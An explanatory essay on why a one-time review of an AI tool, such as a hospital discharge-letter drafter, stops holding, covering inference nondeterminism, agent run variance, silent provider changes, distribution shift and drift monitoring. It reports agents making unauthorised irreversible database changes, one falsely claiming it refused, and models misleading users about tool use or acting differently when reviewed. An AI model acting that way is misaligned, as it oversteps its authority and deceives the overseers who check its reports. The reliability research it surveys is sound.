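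At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make the tool repeatable. The letter can still be incorrect, since a wrong word with the highest score will appear every time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

In practice, the text can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. The scores are sums of many numbers, and because computers round as they add, the result depends on the order of addition. If a computer starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

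The order changes because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and their software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce a different letter at a quiet hour than at a busy one, even though the letter contains nothing from other customers' requests.

These rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they change the text only when two tokens have almost the same score. At higher temperatures, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The model likely gives a dose it copies from the record a probability close to 1, so the dose should be fairly stable. Its probability of mentioning a minor test result may be much closer to 0.5, so that choice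 may be less stable.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the text. *The Unseen Variable* reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change reduces speed, by about 34% on average in a version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes temperature-zero output that depends on whether the server handles a request alone or in a batch.

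If the hospital could make its tool fully repeatable, staff could reproduce a faulty letter and look for the cause. But as with the script that copied the medicines, repeatability alone wouldn't make the next patient's letter correct.

### How small differences grow

An agent's early choices affect everything it does later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt the same 500 software repairs ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a set-up, the share of repairs that succeeded differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this spread.

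Setting the temperature to zero only delayed the point at which two runs diverged. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at a temperature of 1, and at the 56th at zero. In one example at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first run, and to check the source code more generally in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and made the repair. Later choices may have mattered as much as that first difference in wording, but the two runs had the same task and settings and opposite results.

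Each additional step in a task gives repeated runs another chance to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, results varied most on tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks in a single application. Results have less room to vary when an agent solves nearly every task, but even in the best of the twelve set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved only about 64% of the repairs on average.

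### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to describe this variation. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for eight attempts

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43%

while pass@8 is more than 99.99999%. The second figure is relevant if someone can tell which attempt was good, as a programmer can by running automated tests. A hospital that sends letters unread can't do that. If a patient comes in eight times for the same infusion and the record barely changes, all eight letters have to be right.

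The 43% applies only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, in which case its average and its pass^8 would both be 90%. Real agents fall in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so it could do some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever.

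To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task more than k times and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 general research questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

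Outcome consistency was low for all of the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Changes to the live web between runs may explain some of the inconsistency on the research questions, but not on the customer-service tasks, which ran in a simulation.

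A hospital can do more about a tool's errors when they are consistent. Suppose one letter tool always fails for the same 2% of patients, and another has a 2% chance of failing for any patient. Finding no errors in one randomly chosen letter is equally weak evidence that either tool is reliable. But the hospital can learn which patients the first tool fails for and have doctors write those patients' letters, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest for agents that fail predictably. It can't do this with the second tool, because the failures aren't confined to a particular group of patients.

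### Damage that one run misses

Agents that can change records may do damage on some runs and not on others. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) introduced AgentRelBench, which measures how often this happens. It gives an agent 20 tasks in simulated business software and starts each run with a fresh copy of the database. After each run, a program compares the database with its starting state and checks for irreversible changes that the task didn't authorise. In the main task, the agent has to wait for a board's approval before it makes a change.

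Khurdi carried out 2,128 runs with nine models. No task that caused damage did so on every run with the same model, so a single test could have missed the problem. Among the four models used for development, 13 model-task pairs caused damage, and a single run of these pairs showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Khurdi held out three other models until the test plan was fixed, and these produced five damaging pairs. Two commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine, were run separately as an exploratory check.

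| Model | Task | Runs with damage | Chance that one run looks clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | Relink service agreements | 12 of 16 | 25% |
| Mistral Small | Reassign cases | 10 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Mistral Small | Wait for approval | 4 of 16 | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Wait for approval | 12 of 32 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Wait for approval | 4 of 32 | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (exploratory) | Wait for approval | 5 of 32 | 84% |

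The average for the five held-out pairs is 57.5%. Khurdi had required at least eight pairs to count this figure as confirmation, so it describes only these five. The 80% figure also has a weakness, because Khurdi had adjusted the tasks using the same four models.

The weakest model caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and Opus 4.6 on only one. But an auditor would need about 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing any damage, and four runs would more likely than not show none.

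Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage fairly often but not always, so the results don't show how common such damage is in ordinary work. None of the five damaging pairs caused damage every time, but by the formula for a clean record, up to 45% of such pairs could. All runs used a temperature of 0.6, and Khurdi expects that random sampling caused most of the variation. Nobody has repeated the test at other temperatures, though agents in real use commonly run with some randomness.

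The results also suggest that a reviewer should check everything the system changed. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 made the forbidden change and then stated that it had refused. A reviewer who read only that statement would have passed all 12. Across seven models, the software's original checks marked 19 of the 39 damaging runs of this task as successes, because they covered only the fields that the task was meant to affect.

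A ward could use repeated runs with little extra work by having the tool draft Monday's letter 18 times and comparing the medicine lists with a script. The doctor would then need to read only the places where the lists differ. This could reveal a dose that the tool sometimes gets wrong for this patient, but not an error that all 18 drafts share, and it would be evidence about only one patient.

### Rewording the instructions

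Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They then divided each model's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Most of the leading models did well by this measure on customer service tasks, but several did markedly worse on research questions, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search. The newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to rewording. Surprisingly, most models handled failing tools better than rephrased requests.

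This ratio can hide changes in individual results. If a new wording causes errors on eight letters and fixes errors on eight others, accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1, but a doctor's earlier verdict on any of the first eight no longer holds.

Models that check other models' work have the same weakness. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human annotators rated whether pairs of reworded grading instructions called for the same evaluation, and the average score was 76 out of 100. The models' verdicts still agreed poorly across wordings. No single feature of the wording, such as the role it gave the model, consistently explained the disagreement. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording, and that wording was hard to predict.

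The ward's tool uses fixed instructions, so rewording becomes a problem when somebody edits them. If the IT department tidies up a sentence, it has changed the configuration, even if every doctor would read the new sentence the same way. Differences in wording between patient records are changes in the inputs, which raise separate questions.

### Changes on the provider's side

Even if the hospital changes nothing, the provider can change the system it serves under the same model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. On three occasions, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions because of rogue employees or faulty updates. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure also made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to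 one model, so a customer who repeated a single test would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

The same model can give different results when the hardware or software running it changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of chips, and the precision of the arithmetic, affect the accuracy of models that reason step by step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted test scores by up to 16.6 points. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) counts the hosting platform as part of a deployed agent's identity. A hospital's configuration list should include it too.

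In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early attempt to measure such changes by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several sets of test questions. They showed that behaviour could differ between versions. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the versions were publicly known to be different, and the method took thousands of queries. It was too expensive for monitoring one version continuously.

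Their own method is much cheaper. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply and looked for lasting shifts. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in any month. Rates ranged from 2.2 per endpoint per year at one provider to zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they watched for a combined 6.9 years. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a particular change, though one said that it makes changes regularly.

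### A test for silent changes

Most providers don't reveal token probabilities, so B3IT, a test from a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, uses only the text of the replies. It relies on the near-ties that make a model's replies vary at temperature zero. If two tokens have almost the same score, even a slight change to the model can make it pick one of them every time.

1. Send the model many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep five prompts that don't always get the same first word in reply.
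2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each first word occurs. One prompt might give "Yes" 25 times and "No" 25 times.
3. Every day, send each prompt three more times.
4. For each prompt, compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones. The distance between them is half the sum of the differences, so three replies of "Yes" are at a distance of 0.5 from an even split.
5. Average the five distances. Report a change if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

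One prompt would be weak evidence on its own, because an evenly split prompt gives three identical replies a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. But all five would do so on the same day only about once in a thousand days, and the four-day rule makes a false alarm even less likely.

Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes on 53 endpoints. The provider's public log confirmed that in one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. A customer who hadn't read the log would have kept using the old name. Hourly checks of cheap models would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In a later search, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints.

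A system may have changed even if a test detects no change. Some changes, such as a setting that makes replies shorter, may not affect the first word. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three earlier methods could reliably distinguish two models from versions of them stored at lower precision. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model.

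An alarm doesn't show whether the letters have become better or worse, so the hospital still has to decide whether a re-review is needed. The hospital may not be able to run the test if the letter tool's supplier doesn't let customers send their own prompts. If the hospital queries the underlying model directly, it won't notice when the supplier rewrites the instructions for the letters.

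## How changes in inputs and context undo an earlier review

Even if the letter tool runs all year with the same model, instructions and settings, the ward doctor's July verdict can become a poor guide to later letters. The patients may be different, or a letter that would have been right in July may be wrong in January.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe these changes with two variables. X is the input, here the patient's record, and Y is the right output, here what a correct letter would say. P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how often each answer is the right one for that input. Multiplied together, they give the frequency of each pair of input and right answer:

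P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

A distribution shift has occurred if P(X, Y) differs between the reviewed letters and the later ones. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms that can cause such a shift and notes that they may occur together.

In an input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a ward may see more records with nine medicines in January than in July, though such a record calls for the same letter in both months. Events outside the hospital can also cause a shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) mention in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis becomes known.

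In a concept shift, the probability of an outcome given the same input, P(Y|X), changes. For example, troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and newer tests detect amounts that older ones missed. Finlayson and colleagues note that the newer tests changed how doctors interpret a detectable level. If the tool describes any detectable troponin as a probable heart attack, that description may have been reasonable before the laboratory switched tests but misleading afterwards, even though the entry in the record looks the same.

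Outcomes can also become more or less frequent. Suppose every letter has to state whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and an outbreak raises the share who did from 2% to 10%. P(Y) has changed, but P(X|Y) hasn't, because the records of infected patients look the same as before. Researchers call this label shift, using "label" for the right answer. Suppose also that half of the infected patients and a tenth of the others have a record that shows a fever but no test result. The outbreak raises the share of patients with such records who are infected from 9% to 36%. If the tool always writes "no infection" for these records, its error rate on them nearly quadruples.

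### The same tool with a different mix of patients

A change in inputs alone can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose the tool gets 1% of letters wrong for routine patients and 20% wrong for patients on many drugs. In July, 95% of the letters are for routine patients. In January, when there are fewer planned operations and more elderly people with pneumonia, only 60% are.

| Per 1,000 letters | Routine | Wrong | Many drugs | Wrong | Overall error rate |
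|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 950 | 9.5 | 50 | 10 | 1.95% |
| January | 600 | 6 | 400 | 80 | 8.6% |

The overall rate is the average of the two error rates, weighted by how common each kind of letter is:

July: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

January: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

The change of season alone has more than quadrupled the error rate, although the tool writes exactly as well as before for each kind of patient. The effect is the same when doctors start using an approved tool for harder cases.

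A letter picked at random in July had a 95% chance of being routine. A random sample of 59 would include only about three letters for patients on many drugs, and there is a 31% chance that none of the 59 would contain an error. If none did, the doctor would report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. That would be true in July but not in January, even though she reviewed every letter correctly.

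### Carrying old reviews over to a new mix

The July reviews are still useful in January if the doctor noted which kind of patient each letter was for. She can weight each review by how much more common its kind has become, dividing the new share by the old one. A routine letter then counts 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 times, and a letter for a patient on many drugs counts 0.40/0.05 = 8 times. Applied to July's errors, these weights give January's rate:

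0.63 × 0.95% + 8 × 1.0% = 8.6%

This method, called importance weighting, makes the result depend heavily on a few reviews. Suppose the doctors reviewed 1,000 letters in July. Only 50 were for patients on many drugs, and the doctors rejected 10 of those. At 95% confidence, the true error rate for such patients could be from 10% to 34%. Even if the routine rate is exactly 1%, January's overall rate could be from about 5% to 14%.

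With 59 clean reviews, the assurance is much weaker. If three of those letters were for patients on many drugs, they show only that the error rate for such patients is below 63%. The other 56 put the error rate for routine letters below 5.2%. Weighting the two bounds by January's mix gives an upper limit of 28% on the overall rate, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. In July, the doctor could have reported a limit of 5%.

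If she didn't record the kinds, she can still set a limit as long as she knows that no kind of letter has become more than M times as common. Each kind then adds at most M times as much to the overall error rate as it did before, so

new error rate ≤ M × old error rate

In the example, M is 8, so the limit is 8 × 1.95% = 15.6%. The true rate is lower because half of July's errors were in routine letters, which have become less common. Relying on the limit is safe but requires a much larger review. An upper bound of 5% in July becomes 40% in January, so to be confident of a rate below 5% in January, the doctor would have needed about 480 clean letters in July instead of 59.

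Both calculations assume that the error rate for each kind of letter stays the same. If January's patients on many drugs are also sicker than July's, the tool might get 30% of their letters wrong, and the doctor couldn't tell this from the July reviews. The doctor would have to divide the letters into narrower kinds, which leaves fewer reviews of each.

No value of M covers a kind of letter that didn't occur before. Suppose the hospital moves its maternity patients to the ward, and they account for 10% of the letters. The July reviews are compatible with the tool getting all of these letters right or all of them wrong. If the error rate for the other letters stays at 1.95%, the overall rate could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. The hospital may have other reasons to expect good maternity letters, but reweighting the July reviews doesn't provide any. Random reviews can also miss kinds of letter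 that did occur. If a kind makes up 1% of the letters, 59 random reviews have a 55% chance of including none of that kind.

A system can perform much worse on unfamiliar cases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a 2019 competition for software that diagnoses skin conditions from images. The best program's balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, was 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety seen in clinics. It had particular trouble with diagnoses missing from its training images.

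Reweighting also fails if the records have changed but the patients haven't. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, more of the customers really were inactive. In another, a fault in combining two tables set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. Both changes lowered recorded activity, but only the first made customers more likely to leave. The researchers then estimated the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by reweighting older cases.

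| What changed | Average error if one assumes no change in accuracy | Average error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

On the ward, a scan that cuts off part of the medicine list could make a patient on nine drugs appear to be on two. The doctor would count that patient's letter as routine, and her reweighted estimate of the error rate would fall just as the letters began omitting medicines. Before reweighting, she needs to know whether the patients changed or only their records.

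### What counts as context for a language model

A language model responds to everything in its context, though the hospital may think of the patient's record as the whole input. The context can also include earlier messages, documents the software has retrieved, results from tools and any instructions the user has added. The hospital's choice of tools and data sources is part of the configuration, but what they return for a particular patient is input. All of these inputs can change without anyone changing the configuration.

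Suppose the ward doctor reviewed first drafts, but her colleagues now ask the tool for changes, such as a shorter account of the stay or an added test result. Research on programming suggests that these requests could damage parts of the draft that were correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks, each with eight successive requests. Depending on the model, in 40% to 73% of the tasks the program lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Most of the losses followed particular kinds of request, such as handling errors or accepting more general inputs. Although these results come from programs rather than letters, a doctor who approved the first draft has no more reason than a programmer to assume that the fifth still contains the approved parts.

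Answers to medical questions also get worse as a conversation goes on. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) took 238 conversations between patients and verified medical professionals on an internet forum and had five models answer the patients' questions in order. GPT-4o, one of the five, scored all the answers against the professionals' replies. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Across the models, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled. After a wrong answer, the next answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to be wrong. Someone who had reviewed only first answers would have greatly overestimated the quality of later ones.

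Models do worse even when the task stays the same and only its delivery changes, so any extra difficulty in follow-up questions can't be the whole explanation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared five models' performance when they received a complete task at once and when they received it in pieces over several turns. All five did worse with the pieces. Performance fell moderately on turning data into text, the task most like writing a discharge letter. The models that did best on complete tasks weren't necessarily those whose performance fell least. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), performance on mathematics problems partly recovered when the researchers removed a model's own earlier replies from the conversation, because these had often distracted or confused it.

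Retrieved documents don't solve the problem. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), some systems perform worse as soon as a question is split into a series of clues, while others find the right evidence but fail to use it over several turns. However, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some retrieval methods, combining the conversation into one request removed the loss entirely. A hospital could similarly have the tool start again from the record and a complete list of requested changes.

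An earlier review may also stop applying when the language of the inputs changes. Mukundan and colleagues cite evidence that software for detecting toxic comments gives higher toxicity scores to African American Vernacular English than to standard English with the same meaning. A doctor who reviews letters drafted from one hospital's notes may likewise learn little about letters drafted from notes in another language or full of another hospital's abbreviations.

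What counts as a correct output depends partly on how people use it, which isn't part of the input. If a family doctor reads the letter alongside the full hospital record, a missing test result may not matter. If a care home gives medicines directly from the letter, a missing dose could be dangerous. A new use is therefore a concept shift for the hospital, even though nothing has changed for the tool.

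If a system behaves differently when someone is reviewing it, an earlier review also doesn't justify trust in later outputs, because being reviewed is part of the context and the later outputs aren't reviewed.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software to warn of it early. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built such a model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

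The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The change they describe is a concept shift, in which the same fever now often came from a virus.

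But the mix of patients had also changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Daily figures for the 24 hospitals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

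Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from additional patients with alerts. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts how many of the new alerts were false, but the nurses had more alerts to deal with either way.

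The model already performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

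Epic and the University of Michigan researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article, one researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Epic's favourable results and Michigan's poor ones could therefore both be correct by their own standards. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also replied that a higher alert threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases.

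Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It ranked patients much better, with the equivalent of the earlier 63% figure now between 82% and 92%. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Such differences between hospitals are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on outside data.

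### ChatGPT's changing conversations

In a study of ChatGPT, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) separated the effect of changing inputs from other causes. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took conversations users had held with one model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers then compared these rates with the actual rates after release.

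Past conversations were a useful guide. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. To isolate the effect of the inputs, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own time and from the time of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The rates differed by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. That is reassuring for forecasts of very rare behaviour, but on the ward a 2.5-fold increase would turn 20 bad letters a month into 50.

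Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and real use. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to their test set-up rather than to changes in the conversations. Either cause would mislead anyone relying on the forecast, because the context in use would differ from the context in the test.

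The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, since many rates had hardly changed. They were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions in that time.

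Older conversations give less accurate predictions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions for current models were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little agentic work, so there were few relevant examples to reweight.

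### Does open-ended conversation have a distribution?

Reweighting and the bound with M both assume that inputs occur with definite frequencies. Mukundan and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this assumption fails for many uses of AI. They write that the space of possible prompts "has no natural probability measure", and that it is meaningless to ask how probable the next prompt is without very specific context. If no distribution exists, no sample can represent it, and it can't shift. They regard this as a conceptual problem that more data wouldn't solve and that undermines performance guarantees for such systems.

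The argument has some force for a general-purpose assistant. The six sides of a die are alike, which is a reason to give them equal probabilities, but nothing similar determines how likely the next request is to be about Welsh tax law. People also make new kinds of requests when the assistant gains new abilities. Someone who wants a harmful answer will look for the prompts most likely to produce one, and nobody could justify a particular value of M when such a person is choosing the prompts.

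Last month's conversations are a finite collection, so a reviewer can estimate their error rate from a random sample, without assigning a probability to every possible prompt or assuming anything about where the prompts came from. On de Finetti's view, applying that estimate to next month rests on a further judgement that the new cases are like the old ones, and people can have good or bad grounds for it. OpenAI's results are good grounds for that judgement in ordinary ChatGPT use, because the researchers made predictions from old conversations and checked them against new ones. A correlation of 0.91 would be very hard to explain if prompts had no stable pattern. Still, Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

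Mathematical guarantees don't settle whether later inputs are similar enough to the reviewed ones, because they assume this similarity. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, derive an upper bound on how often an AI judge misclassifies another model's replies as safe or unsafe. The proof allows for hostile prompts and conversations of several turns, but it requires the tested and later conversations to come independently from the same distribution. The monitored model, its instructions and the mix of prompts must therefore stay fixed. If a change alters that distribution, someone has to compute the bound again.

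The objection is therefore much weaker for the letter tool than for a general assistant. The tool's inputs are the records of the hospital's own patients, and the hospital can count how many of them are elderly, take many drugs or come from another ward. Mukundan and colleagues leave room for specific contexts like this one. If the hospital gave its staff a chat assistant for any question, 59 clean answers drawn at random would still support an upper limit on the error rate for the month they came from, but the hospital would have far less reason to expect similar questions the next month.

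## Detecting changed inputs without new human labels

A label, meaning a trusted verdict on one output, takes the ward doctor ten minutes. The hospital already has the patients' records, so a program can compare recent records with those from the time of the review and call a doctor only when they differ. Banks do this with the models that score loan applicants, since they may wait a year to learn who defaults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes such comparisons as an early indication that a model's predictions may no longer hold.

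### Building the monitor

1. Choose a reference set. If the doctor drew her letter at random from July's thousand, her verdict is evidence about all of them, so all thousand records can serve as the reference. If she read only short letters, the reference should contain only the records behind short letters.
2. Turn each record into numbers. These can be features such as the patient's age and number of medicines, or an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
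3. Compute a distance between the old numbers and the new ones.
4. Set a threshold above which the monitor gives a warning.

The second step limits what the monitor can detect. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, point out that many different inputs can produce the same features, so the inputs can change while the features don't. A hospital that only counts medicines won't notice a switch from tablets to injections. An embedding captures more, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that reducing text to numbers almost inevitably loses information. Some changes never reach the record, as when a care home starts giving medicines directly from the letter. Embeddings are also hard to act on, because nobody on the ward can tell from a drift in the 212th number what has happened to the patients.

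### Three measures of change

The population stability index compares how common each group of inputs is. If q_j is the share of group j in the reference set and p_j its recent share, then

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and every change adds to it, whether a group has grown or shrunk. In July, 95% of the ward's patients were routine and 5% were on many drugs. In January the figures were 60% and 40%, so the index is

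(0.60 − 0.95) × ln(0.60/0.95) + (0.40 − 0.05) × ln(0.40/0.05) = 0.16 + 0.73 = 0.89

By a customary rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. January is far above the alarm level. But the rule takes no account of how often the tool is wrong for each group. With error rates of 1% for routine patients and 20% for patients on many drugs, the two develop like this:

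| Patients on many drugs | Index | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.95% |
| 14% | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 21% | 0.26 | 5.0% |
| 40% | 0.89 | 8.6% |

The error rate nearly doubles before the index reaches even the lower level.

du Pisanie and colleagues also criticise the rule for ignoring the number of cases and groups. If the ward sorts its patients into ten equally common groups and looks at 50 new records, the index will average about 0.2 by chance alone. About one time in twenty, some group will have no new records, which makes the index infinite. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group. For the ward it is 0.60 + 0.05, or 65%.

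The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no groups, but it works only for quantities with a natural order, such as the number of medicines. It compares the shares of old and new patients at or below each possible cut-off and takes the largest gap. If "many drugs" means more than ten, 95% of July's patients and 60% of January's take ten or fewer, so the largest gap is at least 0.35. With a thousand records from each month, chance would produce a gap above about 0.06 only one time in twenty.

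*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops the third approach, which is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The hospital trains it on half of the records and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. On the ward, a classifier that labels every patient on many drugs "January" and every other patient "July" would be right 67.5% of the time. If nothing had changed, a classifier tested on 1,000 records would score above about 52.6% only one time in twenty, so the change would be obvious.

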